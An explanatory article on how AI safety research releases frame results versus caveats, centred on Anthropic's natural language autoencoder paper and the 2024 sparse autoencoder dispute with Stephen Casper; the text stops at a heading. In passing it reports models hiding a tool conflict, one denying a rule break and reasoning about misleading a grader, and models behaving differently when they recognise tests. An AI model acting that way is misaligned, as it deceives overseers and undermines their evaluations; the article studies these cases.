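# Promotional Framing and Stated Caveats in AI Safety Research

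## What a research release says, and where it says it

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems might cause harm and how people can prevent it. Universities and non-profit groups do some of this research, and the companies that build the systems do much of the rest. When one of these companies publishes a paper, it usually adds a blog post, a social media thread and sometimes material for journalists, which together with the paper make up the research release. The paper itself has a title, an abstract, a body, usually a limitations section and often an appendix.

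The parts of a release can differ in how strong they make the result look. Promotional framing is wording, emphasis, choice of examples or ordering that makes a result look stronger or more important than the evidence alone would. A caveat is any statement by the authors that narrows or weakens a claim, wherever it appears. One release can contain both, with the claim in the title and the caveat in an appendix, so someone who reads only the title will miss the caveat.

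### How researchers look inside a model

Many of the disputed releases concern interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model between input and output. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it can produce the next word. Training sets the rules for those transformations, and developers mostly do not know those rules. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that people understand a network when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve a practical goal, such as tighter control. Their method is to split the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess.

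Splitting a model into parts is already hard, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers instead look for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that each correspond to one concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the technique at the centre of a dispute over a 2024 Anthropic paper, is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few active features from a large set. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a feature. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, and the team found that a feature for "ends in 91" had been active while the model was still reading the problem.

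Researchers use a probe to look for a concept they have chosen in advance. For example, they might record a model's activations while it reads a thousand sentences, half of them French, and train a simple classifier to pick out the French ones. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit, a chain of features in which one drives the next. When researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found features for Texas active on the way to the answer, Austin. They then tried a version of activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activity with activity from another run and measures the effect on the output. When they replaced Texas with California, the answer changed to Sacramento. They also used steering, which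 adds a direction to the activity instead of replacing part of it. When they injected the concept "green" after the first line of a couplet, Claude wrote a sensible second line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

### One result, layer by layer

The method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released in May 2026, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), produces descriptions of activations in ordinary English. The team trains two copies of the model together. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

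FVE = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations)

A reconstruction score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and a score of 1 is perfect reconstruction. The NLAs in the paper score 0.6 to 0.8. False text can still score well, because the score only measures how well the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the text.

Alongside the paper, Anthropic published a post titled *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), with the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". It also posted a Twitter thread, which the forum LessWrong reproduces next to the abstract under the paper's title, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The paper, abstract, post and thread contain very different amounts of information about errors.

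| Layer | What it contains about errors in the NLA's output |
|---|---|
| Title | Nothing; the outputs are "explanations" |
| Abstract | Nothing about false statements; the outputs "read as plausible interpretations" |
| Introduction | False statements, under the name "confabulation", as "a key limitation" |
| Body | A "substantial" rate of false statements, roughly flat through training, and a full section on when they occur |
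| Discussion | A warning that the verbalizer could describe structure that the activation does not contain |
| Appendix | An admission that the prompt behind the starting data "leads the witness" |
| Company post | Near the end, that the explanations "can be wrong"; nothing about the starting data |
| Twitter thread | Half a sentence: the explanations "aren't perfect" |

The release's caveats are more exact in the parts that fewer people read. Someone scrolling through a feed sees the thread, perhaps only its first lines. Journalists, officials and customers are more likely to read the post, and researchers from neighbouring fields are more likely to read the abstract. Hardly anyone needs the appendix except people who want to train an NLA themselves.

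The caveat in the appendix turned out to matter. A verbalizer produces nonsense without preparation, so the team first trained theirs on examples written by another Claude model. The body of the paper describes these examples as summaries of a text, but the appendix shows that the model was prompted to write what a hypothetical language model must be "thinking" as it reads the text. The team concedes that this introduces unknown biases, which it did not study carefully. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study on the Alignment Forum, examines such biases in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Irrelevant statements in the starting data did fairly little harm. But when the starting data consisted of implausible statements, the resulting NLA reconstructed activations nearly as accurately as the others, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Claude's NLAs may be more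 robust, but readers would not learn from the company post that this is a concern.

Announcements can also omit the caveats attached to a paper's numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure how often Claude registers that it is taking a test without writing so. They sampled 50 points in each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if the NLA's text at any of them mentioned an evaluation. They call the 50-point rule arbitrary and advise using the percentages only to compare conditions. Anthropic's post says that, according to the NLAs, Claude knows it is taking a test on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark. The post compares this with less than 1% of ordinary conversations, which is a use the paper supports, but leaves out the warning against reading 26% as a quantity in its own right. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach complains that the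 announcement skips three structural problems that the paper acknowledges. Dubach also repeats the 26% as the share of problems on which the model registers an evaluation.

A post for general readers is sometimes more measured than the paper's abstract. In one experiment, automated auditors had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. The abstract says that auditors with NLAs "outperform baselines and can succeed". The post reports that they succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without NLAs. Neither mentions that the team applied the NLA at a network layer where earlier work had already located the relevant feature, or that NLAs trained at a later layer failed to reveal the motive. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model would not have that earlier work to guide the choice of layer.

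Even technical readers can pass over a caveat they have probably seen. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) points out that the NLA's inventors warned that nothing in the training objective forces the text to be faithful, yet users still treat the reconstruction score as their main criterion. Dingeto took a released NLA for an open model and replaced specific claims in its output with false ones, one at a time. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The test is insensitive, so the true share is probably higher, but a good score is still weak evidence for any single claim.

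### From the post to the headline

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models*, published in July 2026, describes a small set of internal patterns, called the "J-space", each tied to a word that the model could report. In one of the interventions used as evidence, the researchers replaced the soccer pattern with a rugby one, and Claude's answer when asked to think of a sport changed from "soccer" to "rugby". The researchers compared the J-space to a theory of how thoughts become conscious in the human brain.

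This time the main caveat stood near the top. The post says before its first sub-heading that none of this settles whether Claude is conscious. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) takes no position on subjective experience. The headlines instead referred to Claude's thoughts or mind: *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'* (Martindale, 2026), for Tom's Hardware; *Anthropic study reveals the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI* (Tahir, 2026), for a Pakistani newspaper; and Tom's Guide's *We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us*, which went on to say that the AI had "created its own brain space". *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026), written for IBM, found that both friendly and hostile responses often took the company to be claiming that Claude is conscious.

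A well-placed caveat offers limited protection when the framing suggests otherwise. Tahir quotes the company's post on X, which begins with how human thoughts become "consciously accessible" and then reports "something similar in Claude". Anyone who read only those lines saw the analogy without the disclaimer.

### Who checks a release before it appears

Both papers were published without a journal or conference, on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a website where the company's interpretability team posts long papers and short monthly updates. The team would once have submitted to Distill, an online journal for interactive articles, but started making its own web pages when Distill went on hiatus. AI companies now publish much of their research in a similar way.

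Outsiders sometimes look at the research. For the July paper the company invited commentary from experts in neuroscience, philosophy and interpretability, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thank people who commented on a draft. Invited commentators can object, but they lack the power that a journal's referees and editor have, at least in principle, to hold a paper back until its abstract mentions the false statements. In their acknowledgements, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also thank Anthropic's communications team for its support with the "public scientific communication" of the work.

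### Words for what goes wrong

A limitation is a feature of a study's design or execution that restricts what its results show, whether or not anyone mentions it. The leading prompt behind the NLA's starting data is a limitation, and the appendix passage that describes it is a caveat. A decisive caveat changes what a reader should conclude or do. The advice from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to treat individual factual claims in NLA output with scepticism is a decisive caveat, because an auditor who follows it cannot rest a finding on a single line. A hedge, such as "may" or "suggests", lowers the stated confidence without giving a reason. "These explanations aren't perfect" has about the same effect, because it doesn't specify which explanations to distrust.

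Overclaiming means stating more than the reported evidence supports, and underclaiming means stating less than it supports or overstating a system's failures. Calling NLAs worthless because they invent details would be underclaiming, since the false statements usually stay close to the subject of the text, and claims that recur at several points in a passage are more often true. Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes results look more favourable than they are, and have run trials of its effect on readers.

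Safetywashing, a term modelled on "greenwashing", means presenting work as a contribution to safety when it mainly serves reputation or capability. In the older of its two uses, it is a charge that an organisation substitutes publicity about safety for safety work. People disagree over whether the charge implies intent. Some take it as an accusation of bad faith, while others apply it to sincere researchers whose choices have gradually come to suit their employer.

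Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave the word its other use, which concerns benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability and extracted the first principal component, the single direction along which the models differ most. It accounted for about 70% of the variation, and each model's position along it served as a capability score. They then checked how closely the models' rankings on various safety benchmarks matched their rankings on that score. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which developers used as a measure of alignment with human preferences. It was 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. By comparison, two capability tests correlate with each other at 67.5% on average. This comparison slightly favors the paper's argument,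 since a composite of twelve tests is less noisy than any one of them, but a company can still train a bigger model, watch such a benchmark rise and report progress on safety. Ren and colleagues make this claim about many safety benchmarks, not all, and add that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

### Truth, wording and emphasis

People arguing about a release often treat three separate questions as one: whether the result is true, whether the wording describes it accurately, and whether the emphasis misleads.

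Only experiments can settle whether a result is true. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude towards or away from the idea that it was in a test, the NLA's mentions of testing rose and fell, which is decent evidence that the method picks up something real. Later findings are mixed. The original team saw a flat rate of false statements over training in Claude models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that in open models, unsupported details increased even as the explanations became more useful. Bazzani and Mossing, who also worked on the original paper, have since built versions that make fewer false claims, though they found that long training can hurt some kinds of audit (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026).

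Readers can judge a claim's wording by comparing it with the evidence. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, once broke a rule in a training task and added a line denying it. The paper says NLA explanations "suggest" that the model was reasoning about how to mislead a grader, while the company post says NLAs "revealed" that it was thinking about how to avoid detection. Both describe the same experiment, and "revealed" overclaims because nobody can yet directly check an NLA's statements about a model's reasoning. The title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) challenges even the word "explanations".

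Emphasis can mislead even when every sentence is accurate. For example, the individual claims in the NLA abstract hold up reasonably well against the body of the paper, but someone who reads only the abstract has no reason to suspect that any given line of NLA output may be invented. The abstract could have included this caveat in one more clause, without new experiments.

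## The dispute over Anthropic's 2024 sparse autoencoder paper

On 21 May 2024, a team at Anthropic announced that it had extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in use by customers. Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who had published ten predictions about the paper two weeks earlier, replied the same day. He praised the experiments but judged that the paper had fallen short of expectations, and he wondered whether the company's interpretability work was becoming safetywashing. This dispute over emphasis is unusually well documented for AI safety research, and later experiments have tested both sides' beliefs.

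### What the team found

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) addressed whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would work on a model of commercial size. In autumn 2023, the team had shown that an SAE could find "monosemantic" features, which have a single meaning, in a one-layer toy model, but many people doubted that the method would scale.

The team trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. An SAE approximates each activation x as a sum of feature directions:

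x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is the direction that stands for one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature. Training searches for values that minimise the following quantity, averaged over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises heavy use of features, which pushes most of the f's to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

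To work out what a feature meant, the team looked at the texts that activated it. They then "clamped" the feature, holding it at an artificially high or low value while the model ran. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and Greek, and to pictures of it, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. When they clamped this feature to ten times its highest natural value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to a misspelled variable in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the team turned that feature up, Claude reported an error in a correct program.

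In one experiment on deception, the team asked Claude to forget a word, which a model of this type cannot do, and Claude claimed to have forgotten it. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before Claude answered. When the team clamped that feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget.

The paper lists six "Key Results" near the top, none of them with a caveat. The first is "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", and the last is that the team observed features related to "a broad range of safety concerns", including deception and dangerous content.

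### What the same paper conceded

Templeton and colleagues do give one caveat before that list, in their third paragraph. They warn against reading too much into the existence of such features, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are different. They give the decisive caveat much later, in the section on safety-relevant features, where they write that the work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety". They had shown only that many features looked plausibly useful.

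"Scaling Monosemanticity" has a long and blunt limitations section near the end. The researchers had no good way to check whether an SAE had found the right features, because the quantity that training minimises is only a stand-in for interpretability. They wrote that it was "unclear that they're really getting at the fundamental thing we care about". They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set of features, and that finding the rest with existing methods would take more computing power than training the model had. The SAEs' training data also included none of the human-and-assistant dialogue in which people use Claude. Elsewhere, the paper reports that 65% of the 34 million features in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning they never became active over a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million.

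*Scaling Monosemanticity* also acknowledges that its examples were selected. The first four features were chosen for their straightforward interpretations, and the paper calls one demonstration "somewhat cherry-picked". In that demonstration, features for Kobe Bryant, the Los Angeles Lakers and California helped Claude name the capital of the state where Bryant played basketball. On some other prompts, the same analysis found no interesting intermediate steps. In the fairest test, 100 randomly chosen features were easier to interpret on average than 100 randomly chosen neurons. This is good evidence that features are generally more interpretable than neurons, but it doesn't establish how many of the millions of features have a clear meaning.

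Early readers repeated the larger claim. In a blog post also titled *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Willison reported that Anthropic had extracted "millions of understandable features". United Nations University's *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet* described a significant step toward "more responsible and trustworthy AI technologies".

The New York Times ran an article on the same day. Casper suspected that Anthropic had orchestrated it, but acknowledged that it included helpful criticism of the work's limitations. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, spoke in the article of many challenges ahead and added that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". He was presumably referring to scale, but a reader who had never heard of the scaling problem could easily think he meant the danger of AI itself.

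Templeton and colleagues could easily have included the main limitations in the paper's opening, and eventually they did. The original web page had no abstract. In May 2026 they posted a version with one, and in its last sentence they concede that the set of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether the features "faithfully capture model computations".

### Ten predictions and a score

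Casper made the predictions on 5 May 2024. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, preserves their full wording in the question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. The first three describe what researchers had already done with SAEs or similar tools. Casper thought the other seven were less likely, and most of them would have shown that SAEs could compete with other techniques at something useful.

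| Prediction | Probability | Happened | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People inspect what activates features and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| Researchers change the model's behaviour by turning hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| Fine-tuning through the SAE beats standard low-cost fine-tuning | 20% | No | −0.20 |
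| Running a model through its SAE removes abilities it did not show in the SAE's training data | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data contained | 25% | No | −0.25 |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that the training data did not contain | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| Using the SAE to detect anomalies, such as attempts to bypass safeguards | 15% | No | −0.15 |
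| Training the model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No | −0.10 |
| Making arbitrary edits that nobody had picked to suit the SAE | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| **Total** | | **3 of 10** | **−0.74** |

If Casper had given something a probability p, the paper gained 1 − p points for doing it and lost p points for not doing it. On the sixth line, for example, Casper put the chance of a competitive fix for a harmful behaviour at 25%, so the paper would have gained 0.75 points for achieving one but lost 0.25 because it did not. The three successes earned little because Casper had been nearly certain of them.

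The score is weak evidence that Anthropic underperformed. Casper's ten probabilities add up to 3.74, the paper did three of the ten things, and the score is the difference. If the predictions were independent, Casper's own numbers implied about a one-in-three chance that the paper would do none of the seven harder things. Casper forecast the paper rather well, giving more than 50% to each of the three things it did and less than 50% to each of the others. Casper's better argument was about the content of the list, since the paper stopped short of tests in which SAEs would have had to outperform something else.

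Traders on Manifold could bet on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within a year, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The question resolved to "no" in June 2025. Its creator presumed that answer and left a short time for objections, so nobody seems to have checked the list item by item.

### What Casper objected to

Casper called three of the paper's sentences motte-and-bailey claims, meaning bold claims that an arguer swaps for modest ones when challenged and returns to afterwards. The sentences were the first Key Result, "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models"; a description of the features as "highly abstract"; and a statement that SAEs "could recover monosemantic features" from the 2023 toy model. The Key Result can mean that some features in the middle layer of one model make sense to people, or that researchers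 can now interpret large models. The experiments support the narrower reading, but a hurried reader is likely to come away with the broader one.

Casper also criticized the paper's examples as cherry-picked and as "streetlight" demonstrations, after the joke about someone who looks for lost keys under the lamp because the light is better there. When the researchers turned up the bridge feature, the model talked about bridges, which shows that the feature influences the model. But they had found the feature first and then chosen an edit to suit it. Casper wanted them to start with a list of edits that someone else had drawn up and attempt those with an SAE.

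Casper also complained of missing baselines, writing that the paper did not compare SAE edits with any of the many existing ways to change a model's behaviour, such as fine-tuning and simpler forms of steering. This is slightly overstated, because Templeton and colleagues did make a small comparison, using simple probe directions built by subtracting the model's activity on a few negative examples from its activity on a few positive ones. They could not interpret these directions, and steering with them failed in most cases. But the probes were given only the handful of examples used to find each feature, and engineers would normally collect more. Templeton and colleagues left open whether the features' advantage would matter in practice, and said they had not rigorously tested the features against other steering methods.

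The paper also omitted earlier work on interpretability illusions, such as a 2021 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues that Casper cited. In these illusions, the texts that most strongly activate part of a network seem to share a simple concept, but the pattern does not hold on other data. The reference list of the 2026 version still lacks the 2021 paper, although it includes an earlier one by Bolukbasi on gender bias. The methods offered some protection against such illusions. For each of four features, the team had another Claude model grade about a thousand activations, ranging from weak to strong. Strong activations matched the proposed meaning well, and weak ones less so. Those four were among the hand-picked features, so the check is less reassuring for the rest.

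Finally, Casper pointed out that peer review normally catches such problems and that Anthropic did not submit its interpretability papers for peer review. Casper also said that the company and its employees routinely greeted each paper with a wave of posts about groundbreaking progress, always adding that more remained to be done. This led to the charge of safetywashing, which Casper expressed as a growing suspicion about the team's agenda. The evidence in the post concerns emphasis and choice of experiments, and it doesn't establish motive, because a team that sincerely believed in basic science might have written the same paper.

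### The replies

The commenters who answered Casper mostly agreed about the experiments but disagreed about who was to blame. One objected that Anthropic had clearly said that interpretability was far from solved, and quoted Olah's remark to the Times and the admission in the limitations section. This commenter argued that any company or lobbyist who told governments otherwise was responsible for the error. Another wrote more harshly that the lesson was about people lying to governments and had nothing to do with Anthropic's hype.

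Others defended the choice of experiment. One commenter wrote that it is important to know whether SAEs work on large models, and that outsiders cannot test this because they lack access to such models, though they can run many of the tests Casper wanted. The same commenter thought some eye-catching results were important for building excitement about the field. Someone else suggested that hype is socially useful because it attracts sharp criticism and exposes flaws. It did so here, but only among specialists, since Casper's critique appeared on a forum that few New York Times readers visit.

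A commenter who shared some of Casper's concerns made the opposite argument about excitement. Overrating interpretability seemed especially bad to this commenter because researchers hope to use it to detect subtle and dangerous failures, such as a model that behaves well only to deceive its overseers. The commenter also thought Anthropic could do something about the overrating.

Casper called the first commenter's points "basically fair" and agreed that Olah and colleagues did a good job of stating what remained to be done. But Casper replied that if officials believe interpretability is solved, somebody has to ask where they got the idea, and that a sentence like the first Key Result probably contributes. Casper proposed that authors write defensively, in words that hostile readers would find hard to misuse, but admitted that this might take a lot of effort and might not be worth it.

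Defensive writing would have taken little effort in this case. "Some features in one layer of a large model are interpretable" is about as long as the original Key Result and hard to misrepresent as a claim of victory. Defensive writing still has limits, because an advocate can also invent a quotation.

### The letter about the "black box"

Casper's most serious charge was that Anthropic's publicity had reached policymakers in distorted form. The example was written evidence that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz submitted to the UK Parliament. The firm was responding to advocates of AI safety guidelines who point to the "black box" nature of AI models, meaning that nobody can see the logic behind their conclusions. It claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The same passage appears in a letter to President Biden, whose signers included Marc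 Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the programmer John Carmack.

The statement was false, as Carmack and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later admitted. Carmack claimed he had not proofread the letter.

The firm posted the letter to Biden in November 2023, so the May 2024 paper cannot have caused it. Casper did not quite say that it had. Casper was complaining about how Anthropic and its employees present interpretability work in general, and linked to the company's posts from October 2023 as well as the new ones. The earlier SAE paper came out that October, about a month before the letter, so the timing is consistent with this broader complaint.

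Little else connects them. The October paper concerned a one-layer toy model, which Templeton and colleagues later called a "particularly extreme example" of work on small models. No careful reader could have concluded from it that anyone understood a commercial system. Neither Casper nor the commenters produced a citation, a draft or a statement from anyone at the firm linking the sentence to Anthropic. The firm also had a reason to include the sentence, since it was arguing against safety rules for open-source models. Publicity about interpretability may have made the claim sound plausible to the people who signed it, but that is a guess.

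Casper's emphasis shifted in a follow-up later in 2024. Casper still thought the paper had under-delivered and was "somewhat overhyped", but blamed the exaggeration that might mislead policymakers on "less knowledgeable and shamelessly dishonest actors".

### SAEs against simpler methods

In 2024 neither side knew whether SAEs would beat simpler methods at practical tasks, and some specialists already worried that the usual measurements made SAEs look better than they were. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, wrote that when researchers replace a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them, the model's predictions usually become about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq argued that this is hard to see because researchers plot the model's error on a linear scale, where a rise from 1.5 to 2.0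 looks the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, although the first represents a far greater loss of ability. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, agreed with the general point but warned that converting error into computing power is difficult.

By January 2025, people on both sides of the dispute agreed at least on a list of unsolved problems. Casper signed the review by Sharkey and colleagues that set out the list, as did Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey, who had co-written the paper Casper criticised.

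Tests against baselines followed within weeks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) observed that earlier positive results each came from a detailed study of a single example, with baselines of uneven quality. They trained probes to detect concepts under difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled data, where SAEs ought to help by supplying a ready-made set of meaningful features. SAE-based probes did best on some datasets, but adding them to a toolkit of ordinary probes did not consistently improve results. SAEs also looked promising for spotting poor-quality data and misleading correlations, but the team matched those results with simpler methods.

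The researchers had hoped for a different outcome. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes several promising results that "initially tricked" them and then vanished once they worked hard on a baseline. If people looking for a fair comparison were repeatedly misled, a paper with hardly any baselines deserves a good deal of caution, whatever its authors' motives.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a task closer to safety, which was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were not in the detector's training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are simple and need little compute, and the team deprioritized fundamental SAE research for the time being.

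Templeton and colleagues admitted that they could not tell whether their SAEs had found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Templeton and colleagues had reported at least 65% for Claude, but a score of this size does not show that an SAE has found the right features. The artificial data may not resemble the inside of a language model, so the result does not establish that 90% of Claude's features were spurious.

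These results support Casper's main complaint, but they also reflect slightly badly on Casper's own judgment. In the late 2024 follow-up, Casper discussed a forecast that gave a 63% chance that SAEs or similar methods would beat baselines on a practical task within the next year, and thought the figure surprisingly low. Casper had also praised a 2024 study by Marks and colleagues as a model of what Anthropic should be doing. They used SAE features to remove a gender bias from a classifier without labels that would have pointed to it. Casper had asked for baselines but accepted this result without a strong enough one, since deleting the gendered words later turned out to work well on the same task.

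### The laboratories change direction

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) that it had given up the ambition of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and would work instead on problems whose solution would directly help advanced AI go well. The team cited its own SAE research as a cautionary example. For much of 2024 it had measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations with a given number of active features, without knowing how low the error had to be for any purpose. It now thought it should have tested SAEs on practical tasks from the start. It did credit work on scaling SAEs with passing a basic test, because nothing broke when researchers applied them to the largest models. This fairly summarises what *Scaling Monosemanticity* established, though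 the paper's opening suggested much more.

Their favourite example of useful interpretability came from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had apparently fallen to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was adjusting its behaviour. Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being evaluated, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. Casper had asked for this type of practical task, and steering along a suitable direction was enough to do it without a complete inventory of the model's features.

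Some readers thought the change was overdue. One commenter, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of problems in AI safety, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and criticised the community for "genius worship". Another commenter worried instead that a field that accepts only measurable near-term progress may never make a discovery like Newton's or Darwin's, since neither could have explained in advance what his theories would be good for. This objection also applies to Casper's list, which gave almost no credit for basic science. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious vision for the field is "probably dead".

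The problems with SAEs do not discredit interpretability as a whole. Christopher Potts of Stanford has criticised SAEs, but he published a defence of the field in August 2025. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary from Stanford, grants that the search for sparse features sounds reasonable but raises two conceptual problems, the first of which is faithfulness. In 2024, Potts had suggested representation fine-tuning to Casper as another possible useful result of interpretability. This method adapts a model by learning small edits to its internal activity. Casper took the suggestion seriously but thought interpretability had contributed more inspiration than specific knowledge of how a model works.

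In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the company Goodfire, Cammarata goes further and disputes the reason for using SAEs. Researchers turned to SAEs because they believed in superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts together, which then have to be untangled. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition and that people can now understand most neurons directly. This conflicts with the comparison by Templeton and colleagues, who found randomly chosen neurons much harder to interpret than features, though Cammarata thinks weak tools exaggerated the problem in earlier studies. If Cammarata is right, the 2024 paper oversold its method, and researchers have been too pessimistic about how well they can understand neural networks.

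Anthropic has kept using SAEs. A June note in its *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduces a new variant and calls SAEs "a valuable tool". The company has also put much of its effort into other methods, including the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Subhash Kantamneni, a lead author on their paper, also led the earlier sceptical study of SAE probes.

The team formally announced its change of direction on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey wrote that the team had historically tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the previous year had moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

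In 2024, Templeton and colleagues mentioned reliable detection of deception as a long-term hope, and Casper wanted the team to take up this kind of practical work sooner. Lindsey attributes the change in priorities to recent developments. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and some have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Those reasons were much weaker in May 2024, so adopting new priorities does not amount to admitting that the old ones were wrong at the time.

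## What pushes authors and labs to stress the positive

Templeton and colleagues did not put their main limitations at the top of their paper until two years after publishing it. Authors in every field make similar choices, usually without lying, because a strong-sounding result helps them get into conferences, win grants and find jobs. Researchers at AI companies also have employers with products to sell, investors to attract and laws to influence. Many of these pressures are well documented, but it is much harder to show that one of them changed a particular paper, since authors seldom explain why they chose one title or example over another.

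### Getting past the reviewers

Reviewers at the big machine learning conferences tend to reward novelty. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes how this affects experiments. A typical paper makes several changes to a model and reports that the result beats earlier ones. Learning which change mattered requires an ablation study, in which the authors remove the changes one at a time and measure again. If they skip it, readers may credit all the changes when only one made a difference, so the paper looks like a larger contribution although the authors did less work. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a case in which researchers traced a series of published improvements to better tuning of the training settings. With equal tuning, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best.

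Lipton also recalls that, early in his PhD, an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations. The colleague did not approve of the system but knew that equations, even ones that are hard to follow, tend to convince reviewers that a paper is deep. Some authors similarly fear that reviewers will treat an admitted weakness as a reason to reject a paper.

The field's growth probably makes this worse. NeurIPS, one of its main conferences, accepted fewer than 100 papers in 1987 and about 4,500 in 2024. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that this kind of growth leaves fewer experienced reviewers per paper, and that overworked reviewers miss subtle faults such as misleading terms. A reviewer who does notice a fault may still accept the paper, because rejecting it doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix the fault before the next conference. Lipton and Steinhardt call this whole account of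 causes speculation, and they include their own papers among their examples of these faults.

Some early readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's paper thought that a faster, messier research process might produce faster progress. A 2012 paper on image recognition, for example, introduced several techniques without ablations, and some of them later turned out to be unnecessary. But the results were so important, and the experiments needed so much computing power, that waiting for ablations might not have been worthwhile. Lipton and Steinhardt accept the point but reply that higher standards often take only a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing. The defence is also weaker for missing caveats than for missing experiments, because adding a caveat to an abstract doesn't require running anything.

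### Counting promotional words

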